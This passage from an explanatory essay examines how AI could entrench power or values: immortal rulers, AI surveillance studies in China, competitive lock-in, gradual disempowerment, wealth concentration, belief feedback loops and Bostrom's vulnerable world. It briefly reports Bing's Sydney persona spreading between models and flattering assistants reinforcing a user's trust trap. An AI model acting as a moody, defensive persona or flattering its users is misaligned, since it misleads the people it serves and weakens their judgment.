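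It is hard to judge from history whether the risk would keep falling. A secure government has time to remove rivals, rewrite electoral law and improve its surveillance, but the constitutional record in the previous section shows no smooth decline in risk. MacAskill argues that technology could remove the old causes of failure one after another, though a ruler who had to wait for it would need luck to stay in power until then.

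MacAskill expects that some people would try to entrench their beliefs. Popes and monarchs have often tried to eliminate rival ones. The Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229 killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Mary I of England burned Protestants and made everyone attend Catholic Mass, but her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Mass a few years later. These cases are better evidence that people in power want to entrench their beliefs than that they can. Even the Church, which destroyed the Cathars, lost much of Europe to Protestantism two centuries later.

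He also thinks that fear would drive leaders as much as ambition. A government that believes in democracy might think it reckless to leave a future fascist takeover possible, and a fascist government would fear a democratic one. Very rapid technological change would make such fears more urgent. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, his short summary of the essay, puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at over one in three. This is a personal estimate. The case for escape velocity is much weaker if technology changes slowly enough for rulers to die in office as they do now.

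### Rulers who do not die

MacAskill asks what Stalin would have done if he could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AI to imitate him closely. He could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Most dictators who lose power are ousted by the people around them, as discussed in the previous section. Stalin would have avoided this threat because the copies would have shared his aims.

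Copies of Stalin might not share his interests. He wanted power for himself, and each copy might want it for itself. The copies would also diverge as soon as they held different posts and heard different reports. A regime of copies would probably be stable only if the original wanted something that all of them could pursue together, or if its designers removed the ambition to lead from every copy but one.

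Longer lives would also change what rulers want. A seventy-year-old dictator who cares only about himself has little reason to make his regime last until 2150. If he expected to be alive then, self-interest would be reason enough, and AI advisers could tell him how. Biological treatments that stopped ageing would have the same effect as uploading.

A mortal ruler could instead choose his successors' values. People already choose, within limits, what AI systems prefer, and MacAskill thinks that most future beings will probably be AI systems that somebody designed. Parents or governments might eventually be able to choose children's preferences too. The ruler would then not have to worry about heirs dropping his policies, and would need much less surveillance.

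Adults might also alter themselves. MacAskill imagines a party member who makes his loyalty irrevocable to prove its depth. If some officials did this, the rest might have to follow or look disloyal, and a ruler could make it a condition of promotion. Such an official would be as reliable as a machine but would remain a person with experience and standing. None of these technologies exists in the form the argument depends on, and nobody knows whether human loyalties can be changed precisely.

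### Less disruption from outside

Foreign competition has ended many regimes, so a ruler who controls everyone at home is still vulnerable to it. One way this could change is if one country, coalition or person became far stronger than everyone else in the world.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a simple model of how a small lead could have this result. Suppose economic output grows as e^(t²), so that growth accelerates, and country A is one unit of time ahead of country B on the same curve. The ratio of their outputs is then e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1). At *t* = 1, A's economy is about 20 times as large as B's, and at *t* = 2 it is about 150 times as large. Under ordinary exponential growth, e^t, the ratio would stay at about 2.7. The model assumes B cannot copy A's inventions or buy its products. Late developers have often done both, so the real gap might be much smaller.

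A leader could deliberately widen its lead. It might buy up rare minerals or chip-making capacity before others realised their importance, file huge numbers of patents, or build solar farms on the high seas and in space, where ownership law is unclear. It could also use its temporary influence to write international rules that suit it.

A world dictator could still leave the future open by giving up power or reflecting carefully on how to use it, but MacAskill thinks both are unlikely. People improve their moral views partly by having to defend them, and nobody could make a world dictator listen to an argument. MacAskill also expects the kind of person who wins a contest for that much power to be more sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic than average. If so, the outcome could be much worse than rule by someone chosen at random.

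Outside disruption could also end without a single winner. In a defence-dominant world, defending territory is much easier than conquering it, so even weak states can survive. Castles and trenches gave defenders this kind of advantage until attackers developed cannon and tanks. If there were no new weapons left to invent, the advantage might last. Every regime in power at that point would then be safe from its neighbours, including democracies that might otherwise have been conquered and tyrannies that an alliance might otherwise have overthrown.

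Space could also make early advantages permanent. If star systems are easy to defend, those who claim them first keep them, as the third section described. MacAskill argues that the claims could come soon after an intelligence explosion. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output could send small spacecraft at near light speed to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each craft would carry an AGI and tiny robots that could build an industrial base and a radio telescope, then wait for instructions.

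Energy is only one obstacle. Nobody has built such a craft, and nobody knows whether a settled star system could hold off an attacker with better technology. The claimant would also have to keep control of settlements that an order might take thousands of years to reach. A claim in space would therefore preserve the claimant's power only if the AI systems sent there kept their original values.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

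Today's governments have none of these advantages, but some of them already use AI to control their populations. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed test of whether this works. It combines data on 9,267 episodes of protest and other unrest in China from 2014 to 2020, which the GDELT database extracted from news reports, with almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. Of the contracts, 28,023 were between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. One of these, with a municipal police department in Heilongjiang province, was for a system to cover at least 30 million people.

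Local police bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had increased only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

The effect of facial recognition on unrest is hard to measure because the places with the most facial recognition often have the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get round this. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as rain or thunder affect whether people in a given prefecture protest too. The researchers identified the weather that tended to go with unrest, then compared how much it raised unrest in prefectures with different amounts of police AI.

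In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in favourable weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation higher, the increase was about 0.69, or a quarter less. Where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, AI cut the effect by at least half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, which suggests that the police gained from being able to recognise people, not just from filming them.

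Better administration in the prefectures that buy a lot of AI could also explain the result. But in that case, AI bought by banks, hospitals, schools and other public bodies outside the security services should have had the same effect, and it did not. Past unrest did not explain the result either. The main estimate is somewhat imprecise and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, though it passes once the researchers allow for differences in population. Some doubt about the cause remains because the police chose where to buy the technology, even though nobody controlled the weather.

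A year after buying facial recognition, police departments hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. That change is a small step towards a police force that depends on fewer people. Companies that won contracts after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly 49 per cent, and became three times as likely to begin exporting. Spending on repression funded better technology, which could make repression more effective, much as each typist trained on QWERTY made the next QWERTY machine more useful.

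The study covers seven years of unrest, which is shorter than the first period in the table. It measures protests, but a regime can survive thousands of them, and it can also fall because a dozen leaders quarrel. Escape velocity requires the chance of losing power to keep falling, and a lower level of unrest does not show that it is. Beraja and colleagues also say that China's stability does not rest mainly on AI, and that other weaknesses of autocracy, such as the risk that the state will seize a successful company, could outweigh the cycle they describe.

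*How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) quotes an MIT economist who expects autocracies to look less violent as they get better at stopping unrest before it starts. A visitor could not easily tell such a country from one whose people were content.

### Fear that fades and safety that people like

The effect of surveillance on ordinary behaviour may wear off. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, studied people's behaviour as two pilot surveillance projects arrived in China. They used fieldwork and national social surveys that happened to coincide with the projects. New surveillance made people considerably more compliant, because they watched themselves and one another. The increase then faded as people got used to the cameras and learned what they could do without punishment, and further surveillance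 did not sustain it.

If this pattern is general, a ruler who relies on people feeling watched must keep finding new ways to make them feel it. Facial recognition may be different, because the police can identify an organiser whether or not she fears them. Chen and Zhan measured compliance and Beraja and colleagues measured unrest, so both could be right. Together, their results suggest that surveillance helps a government in the long run more by finding particular people than by intimidating everyone.

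Some people also welcome surveillance cameras. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an eye on the villain*, found that Chinese cities with denser camera networks had steeper falls in crime between 2014 and 2019, especially in crimes committed in public view. Cities with local camera manufacturers tended to install more cameras for reasons unrelated to crime, and the researchers used this to separate the effect of the cameras from that of other policies. People in heavily monitored cities felt safer, were more satisfied with the government and worked longer hours. A regime could gain support this way without frightening anyone, and a later government that wanted to remove the cameras would have to justify the risk of more crime.

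Democracies use similar systems. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI makes authoritarian practices cheaper, extends their reach and obscures who is responsible, rather than creating them. According to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, the study examined six systems used for mass surveillance, predictive policing or the manipulation of information. One was the network of number-plate cameras that the American company Flock Safety runs for neighbourhoods and businesses. The study chose systems with enough reliable information available, so the cases show what can happen in a democracy but not how often. An elected leader who wanted to entrench himself might find much of the equipment already in place.

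### Misled rulers, divided elites and better-equipped opponents

Dictators have always had trouble finding out what their subjects think, because people who fear punishment say what seems safe. A surveillance system trained on their messages may capture only what they consider safe to say. Local officials add to the problem by reporting good news. A government with more data could then become more confident without becoming better informed, and a change in the public mood might take it by surprise.

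Xu (2020) argues that digital surveillance reduces this problem. A government that cannot tell its opponents from everyone else has to buy off the whole population, which is expensive. Once it can identify them, it can repress those few in advance and spend less on the rest. This argument is persuasive for organised opposition, because people who plan a protest have to contact others and meet them, but it is weaker for discontent that nobody has acted on yet. The government would also have less reason to keep ordinary people satisfied, so its mistakes might accumulate until far more people had a grievance than it could single out.

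*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a comment from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, calls China perhaps the strongest test of the claim that AI empowers authoritarian control. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against pandemic restrictions, despite one of the most sophisticated systems of censorship and surveillance ever built. The government abandoned most of the restrictions within weeks. The protests show that surveillance had not made collective action impossible. But the Communist Party remained in power, and a government that can give way on one policy may be harder to overthrow than one that cannot.

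Opponents can also use new technology. Social media has helped protest movements in many countries, and the Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #12* describes efforts to give human rights defenders private AI tools that run on their own machines. It also reports on recent youth protests in India, where police scanned the crowds with 360-degree cameras and facial recognition, and activists responded by going to court. Such tools may not restore the balance, because both sides can run an AI model but only the state has the police databases, and it can shut down the internet. The Indian activists' best resource may be judges who can order the police to stop, and activists don't have that resource in countries where the ruling party removes such judges.

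*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure. Its first reason is that threats of prison keep human officials in line but cannot work on a language model, so machines would not be truly loyal. Its second is that automation would create large numbers of redundant and resentful citizens. The first reason matters only if developers cannot make AI systems reliably obedient without threats. The redundant citizens would have more reason to rebel but fewer means, because they could no longer strike.

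Splits within the elite are the most serious of these dangers for a ruler, since many dictators have been overthrown by their own associates. Automation might make such splits more dangerous. A general who turns against the government today has to persuade other officers to join him, which takes time and exposes him to informers. If one set of credentials controlled the whole army, an interior minister or chief engineer who obtained them could take over within hours. The ruler could require several people to approve every important command, but then he would again depend on people who could refuse.

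A successful plot of this kind would remove the ruler but not necessarily the regime. The new ruler would inherit the automated army, the cameras and the list of opponents, and would have the same reasons as the old one to keep them.

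## Entrenchment that nobody chooses

Competition can make an arrangement permanent even if no ruler is trying to preserve it. If every country or company that refuses a practice loses ground to those that adopt it, the practice spreads whether or not anyone wants the result. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world "in a direction that almost no one would have chosen".

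### Futures that competition decides

Assadi's test compares the world that competition produces with the one that the most powerful actors would have chosen beforehand if they could. The difference must be large and lasting. A compromise that leaves everybody a little dissatisfied does not count, because people agreed to it. Neither does competition that people set up on purpose, such as an election. The test does not require the result to be bad.

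Assadi's main historical example is farming, which feeds more people from the same land than hunting and gathering. Farming communities grew larger and tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in the history of the human race, but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, since nobody chose it for humanity. Stone Age people had no means of making such a choice together.

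Industrialisation later changed farming societies greatly, so competition did not fix their way of life for ever. Assadi suggests that it could do so in a future without new inventions, because whatever worked best at the final level of technology would go on working best. Competition could also change what the competitors want. Suppose that digital minds do most of the world's work, and that employers make more copies of those that enjoy work or fear failure. After many rounds of copying, most digital minds would have these traits. A world government that then stopped the competition would be choosing on behalf of a population whose wants competition had already changed.

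The present does not look much like this. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, though Assadi thinks they would be safer and more competitive if they didn't. He gives two reasons why the freedom to keep uncompetitive policies may be temporary. People now have far more than they need to survive, but if growth in output eventually stops, population growth could use up the surplus. Technology also changes too quickly for any practice to displace all its rivals before conditions change again, but if change slowed, the more competitive practices would have more time to spread.

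Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future:

- **A world government** could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants.
- **Strong multilateral coordination** could do the same without a central authority. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey agreed to limit licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves.
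- **A strong defensive advantage** would let a community ignore its competitors. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

Each condition makes choice possible but does not guarantee it. A world government could still let competition continue, and a safe community could still drift. If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are missing, its probability is at least the chance that they are all missing. Someone might put the chance of no world government at 60 per cent, the chance of no strong coordination in that case at 70 per cent, and the chance of no defensive advantage if both are missing at 50 per cent. The minimum is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21 per cent, assuming that neither extinction nor an AI takeover happens first. If all three figures were 20 per cent, the minimum would be 0.8 per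 cent. But the conditions are probably related, since a world that cannot agree on a government may struggle to agree on anything else.

Technology might make agreement easier. Governments could put large sums in escrow and lose them if they broke a treaty, or jointly build machines to enforce it. But one side could hide a trick in a joint machine. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write inspection software for nuclear disarmament that looked honest to expert readers but accepted fake warheads. The winning program could be made to accept an object containing very little fissile material. Rivals who built an AI system to enforce their treaty would have to look for the same kind of trick in a far more complicated machine.

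Assadi notes that his argument has the awkward implication that the more competition decides history, the less anyone can expect to achieve by trying to stop it.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* applies a similar idea to the replacement of people by AI. No AI system in the argument has to plot against anyone, and capabilities can improve slowly. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
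2. People keep them this way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also respond to people because they cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on changing the law.
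6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of it for over a century. A customer can buy coffee, even if nobody involved cares about her, because thousands of strangers earn money by growing, shipping and serving it, and because somebody needs her work and pays her for it.

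Firms would have strong reasons to break this chain. An AI system can work all night, and a company can copy it in minutes, while a new surgeon takes many years to train. A company that had people check every decision would be slower than its rivals. The change might begin before the technology was ready, because students and employers would stop paying for training in skills they expected machines to acquire.

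People might still become richer. Suppose their spending grows by 2 per cent a year in an economy that grows by 10 per cent. After fifty years they would spend about 2.7 times as much as now, but its share of the economy would have fallen from 70 per cent to less than 2 per cent. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet their basic needs, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy, even though entertainment might be almost free.

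Culture has depended on people to create and spread it, so an ideology that destroys its followers usually disappears with them or loses to a less harmful rival. This has limited how much harm ideas could do. If AI systems also created, spread and consumed ideas, a harmful ideology could outlive the communities it ruined.

States need citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. *Gradual Disempowerment* traces much public education and many political rights to this need, and says investment in education helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. If the invented country from the first section raised nearly all its revenue from a dozen data centres, its government would lose little money by closing the schools.

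Oil states offer a rough comparison. Saudi Arabia's monarchy has long paid for much of its government with oil and does not tax its citizens' salaries, which fits the argument. Norway also became rich from oil but remained a democracy, and its strong institutions predated the discovery. This suggests that a country might preserve its citizens' influence if it secured their rights before it stopped needing their work. Neither country is a close parallel, because both still need people to run nearly everything.

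The paper argues that people could fail to stop their influence from shrinking, even if they saw it happening and could vote, because the three systems would weaken one another's defences. For example, voters might want a law to protect jobs, but the companies that gained from automation would have more money to oppose it and better tools for changing voters' minds. This explains why resistance could fail, but doesn't show that it would. Rich industries have lost political fights before, and AI advisers that really served their users could warn them early and help them organise.

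*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another weak point in scenarios of this kind, their assumption that AI will progress without interruption while people gradually lose their power. Mass unemployment could bring strikes, riots or a financial crisis, any of which might stop investment in AI long before people lost control. The assumption is easier to defend for relative disempowerment, since people whose incomes were rising would have less reason to revolt.

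Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that officials who respond to whatever attracts attention move their best analysts from preventing problems to managing crises. After enough crises, nobody is left who can do the preventive work or challenge an AI system's advice. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with common safeguards. These estimates come from a model, not from any observed government, so they are much less informative than the mechanism.

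The case for gradual disempowerment most lacks evidence about how much of today's good government depends on the need for human labour. *Gradual Disempowerment* says this dependence is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it. The lack of such a society to compare with also makes the dependence hard to measure.

### Wealth when wages stop mattering

People might keep political control of AI and still end up with a distribution of wealth that hardly anyone could change. The economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality spirals upward unless governments stop it. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel (audio edition by Askwho Casts AI), says most economists thought he was wrong about the past. It considers whether he might be right about a future in which robots do the work.

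In the talk *New thoughts on capital in the twenty-first century* (Amara), Piketty says that the return on capital tends to exceed the economy's growth rate in the long run. This leads to a high but "not infinite" concentration of wealth, which increases as the gap between the two rates widens.

Diminishing returns are a strong reason to doubt that wealth can keep growing faster than wages while people still work. A workshop with ten employees gains a lot from its first ten machines but very little from its hundredth, because nobody is free to run it. As owners accumulate machines, the return on each one falls and workers become more valuable. Robots that could run the machines would remove this limit, although shortages of land or energy might create another.

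Suppose wages have become negligible and capital returns 10 per cent a year. Two families each start with $1 million. One reinvests 90 per cent of its return, so its wealth grows by 9 per cent a year. The other reinvests half, so its wealth grows by 5 per cent. After fifty years the first family has about $74 million, roughly 6.5 times the second family's $11.5 million.

The thrifty family at first spends a fifth as much as the other family. After about 43 years it spends more, while still reinvesting nine-tenths of its return. A third family that starts with nothing has no return to reinvest and no wages to save, so it stays at nothing however thrifty it is. In an economy with wages, its members could save part of their pay.

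With no wages, all income in such an economy comes from capital, and the economy grows only as fast as owners reinvest that income. The return on capital must therefore also exceed growth, unless owners reinvest all of it.

Taxes change these results in different ways. The table assumes that each family keeps reinvesting the same share of its after-tax return.

| Policy | Thrifty family's lead after 50 years | After 100 years |
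|---|---|---|
| No tax | 6.5 times | 42 times |
| 50% tax on returns | 2.6 times | 6.9 times |
| 2% yearly tax on all wealth, spent on public services | 6.5 times | 42 times |
| The same wealth tax, with the revenue split equally between the two families and invested | 3.0 times | 3.7 times |

A tax on returns slows the divergence because it reduces the difference between the families' growth rates. A flat tax on wealth has no effect on the ratio by itself, since it takes the same fraction from both families. If the revenue from the wealth tax is shared out, however, the ratio never rises above about 3.9, because the payments are larger for the poorer family relative to its wealth. Payments would also give the family with nothing something to invest. A progressive tax, with higher rates on larger fortunes, could also limit the gap.

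All this depends on governments being able to collect the tax. Suppose two equally thrifty families live in a country that takes half of all returns, and one moves its capital to a country that takes nothing. After fifty years, the family that moved its capital is about 8.2 times as rich as the other. Governments that feared losing investment would then have a reason to cut their rates, even if they would all prefer high rates everywhere. This is the kind of competition Assadi describes, and coordination between governments could again prevent it. A government acting alone could tax things that cannot be moved, such as land, mineral deposits and, to some extent, existing power stations and data centres.

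A country with negligible wages would have little to tax except capital. Its budget would depend on the owners of capital, who would also have the most money to spend on politics. Redistribution is therefore easier to introduce while most voters still earn wages and the government still needs their labour.

The arithmetic is certain, but nobody knows whether returns would stay at 10 per cent. Fortunes also tend to break up when heirs divide, spend or badly invest them, so a lead that takes fifty years to build might not survive the next two generations. The lead would be more secure if its owner did not age, or if an AI system managed the family's money under rules that the heirs could not change.

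### Beliefs that return to their source

Something similar can happen to opinions when AI systems learn from people who have learned from AI systems. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody, defensive character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations and newspapers wrote about them, so Sydney became part of the training data for later models. *Gradual Disempowerment* reports that a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in a model from a different company. The harm was slight, but the example shows that a pattern can spread from one AI system to others through public culture.

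Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, examine whether this kind of feedback could entrench false beliefs. In their mathematical model, many users and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. At every step, each user takes a new, imprecise measurement and sees the AI's estimate. The AI bases its estimate on the users' beliefs. Each user treats the AI as an independent source, so she counts her own opinion as new evidence when it comes back to her mixed with everyone else's.

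The result depends on how much weight the AI gives each user (λ₁) and how much each user gives the AI (λ₂), where a weight of 1 means full trust. One unit of confidence among the users becomes λ₁ units in the AI. Each user then gets λ₁λ₂ units back, so *n* users get back *n*λ₁λ₂. If that product is greater than 1, old confidence grows with every round trip and eventually outweighs new measurements. With 100 users, weights of 0.2 give a product of 4, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer, while weights of 0.05 give 0.25, and the group approaches the truth.

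"Wrong" here means anything other than exactly right, so the theorem gives no estimate of how large the error will be. It also assumes that users never realise they are hearing their own views. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each opinion less as a group gets larger, so millions of users would not automatically push the product above 1.

They then ran a text-based simulation of a hundred agents, all played by the small language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority" that seemed to be an expert but had only read the agents' own opinions. On all four topics, the agents ended close together near one extreme or the other. On one topic, their average position moved from about the middle of the scale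 to around 0.9 out of 1.

This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language, but the design made agreement likely. The researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no outside evidence. The agents and the authority were also copies of the same model, so they may have started with the same leanings.

The evidence from real people comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages, picked out those related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. Over the year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5.

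The researchers also looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a new version of a model, because most other influences change gradually. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could study, though other measures gave mixed results for one of them. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

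The data record what people typed, which may not be what they believed. Someone who starts using a chatbot mainly for homework will mention fewer moral ideas without having changed her mind about any of them. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why the drops occurred and call for randomised experiments. The data partly fit the hypothesis, but they do not show that any belief has become hard to change.

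### Assistants that remember old values

A shared AI system might make people more alike, but a personal assistant could instead hold each person to her past views. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, models the second possibility with equations and a simulation of 1,000 users, each with an assistant, but includes no observations of real users.

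Each simulated user's values are a list of 60 numbers. A second list, which changes over time, represents the values that would best suit current conditions. Four things move a user's values: chance, her neighbours' views, her own experience of current conditions, and her assistant. The assistant keeps a running average of her past values and pulls her current values towards that average.

According to the equations, when conditions change at a steady speed, the values of a user without neighbours trail behind by (α + λ)/(λ*w*) times the change in one step. Here α is the assistant's influence, λ is how fast it updates its picture of her, and *w* is how fast she learns from experience. The simulation's default settings are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05.

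| Assistant's influence (α) | Assistant's updating speed (λ) | How far the user trails, in steps of change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 24 |

A typical assistant in the model therefore doubles the delay, while one that updates quickly adds little. The user may not notice the delay, because she judges the assistant by how well it matches her own values, and the two can agree closely while both are out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery makes the trap worse, because a flattering assistant seems to understand her better than it does.

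The researchers also simulated a sudden, extreme change in conditions. Users with a weak assistant ($α$ of 0.1) soon adapted, while those with a strong one (0.5) were still badly adapted, and still relied on their assistants, when the run ended 120 steps later. Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in, but their equations imply a long delay. For a single user at the default settings, the gap after one change always closes eventually. Its slowest part shrinks by about two-thirds every 46 steps with the weak assistant and every 128 steps with the strong one. Values could stay out of date indefinitely only if conditions kept changing.

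The delay can also spread to institutions. In one version of the model, laws and customs partly follow what the population already values. If institutions respond to people as fast as people learn from conditions, a society without assistants changes at half the speed of the outside pressure on it, and one with default assistants changes at a third of the speed of that pressure. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation, because citizens' outdated values hold back institutions and outdated institutions give citizens less reason to change.

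The proposed remedy is an assistant that reduces its influence, and updates faster, when its user falls behind. This works well in the simulation because the program has exact information about which values suit current conditions. A real company would have to estimate that, and would then be deciding which way its customers' values should move.

The model treats adapting to new conditions as an improvement, although those conditions might be a campaign against human rights. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that, in that case, assistants that held people to their earlier values could be protective. The simulated population also has no births or deaths. In a real society, children's assistants would have no record of older values to pull them back to, which might shorten the delay in adapting considerably.

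## The vulnerable world hypothesis

Rivalry between states can lead to catastrophe as well as lock-in. A single person can also cause a catastrophe if no state stops them. The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that some technology will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless governments first become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (partly harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one through luck rather than careful policy.

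### Easy nuclear weapons

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had called the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a bomb could be made with just a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

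Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret. But he could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the idea. If the American government had closed every physics department, the expelled students would have wondered what was so dangerous, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have found it independently.

Once bombs had destroyed a few cities, governments might confiscate glass and batteries and execute anyone who hid them. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble another bomb. The knowledge of how to make the bombs survives and threatens any civilisation that later recovers enough to make sheet glass.

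### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom's exact claim is conditional. If technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is his name for a world order with three features:

1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
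2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have widely varied motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is more than double the combined share of the population killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world output by 15 per cent or less, and most of the loss lasted only a few years.

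Humanity could recover from such an event, so it would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one. Bostrom sets the threshold there because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance or world government. Someone who values national sovereignty might still give it up to avoid a nuclear holocaust.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed. An invention can remove a vulnerability, for example by providing an affordable defence, and a world that remains vulnerable can still prevent the disaster by changing how it governs itself.

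### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom identifies four kinds of vulnerability and illustrates each with an imaginary case. Each case mainly defeats one of the four institutional abilities from the first section (collective decision, enforcement, restraint and revision), though Bostrom does not use this framework himself.

Easy nuclear weapons (Type-1) create a problem of enforcement. Almost everyone agrees that nobody should blow up a city, and every state forbids it, but no police force can stop everyone who might try. The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. The biologist in the invented country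 of the first section poses this kind of threat.

In Bostrom's "safe first strike" case (Type-2a), powerful states have a strong incentive to do something devastating. During the Cold War, neither superpower could expect to destroy all the other's missile submarines, so an attacker would have faced retaliation. Suppose that submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would have survived almost unharmed, and each would have feared that the other was about to strike.

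This prevents restraint, because no authority stands above both governments. Better domestic enforcement would not help and might make things worse. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda.

In "worse global warming" (Type-2b), Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that temperatures would rise by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C. Billions of people, rather than any powerful actor, would ruin civilisation by burning fuel, each for a small gain. Enforcement would be fairly easy, since emissions build up slowly and a state can punish polluters afterwards. Agreeing to cut emissions would be harder, because each state would prefer the others to bear the cost.

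A "surprising strangelets" disaster (Type-0) could happen without malice or rivalry. A physics experiment might start a process that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter, destroying the planet. Physicists have analysed this possibility and consider the chance negligible, but their analysis could be wrong. In 1954, for example, American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield between 4 and 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because a form of lithium they had assumed was inert contributed more than the form they had counted on.

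Governments usually revise the rules after an accident, but a Type-0 accident would leave nobody to revise them. Bostrom counts a case as Type-0 only if well-coordinated decision-makers would also have gone ahead with the technology, mistakenly believing that its benefits outweighed its risks.

### One person in a million

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. The figure is a guess, because nobody has counted them.

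Suppose all 8,000 can obtain a weapon of mass destruction, each tries once, and the police have a 99.99 per cent chance of stopping each attempt. The chance that they stop every attempt is 0.9999⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 45 per cent. With 8,000 attempts every year, the chance of a decade without a successful one would be about 1 in 3,000.

The table shows how the chance of stopping everyone depends on how many people can obtain the means and how reliable the police are.

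| People able to obtain the means | Police stop 99% of attempts | Police stop 99.9% | Police stop 99.99% |
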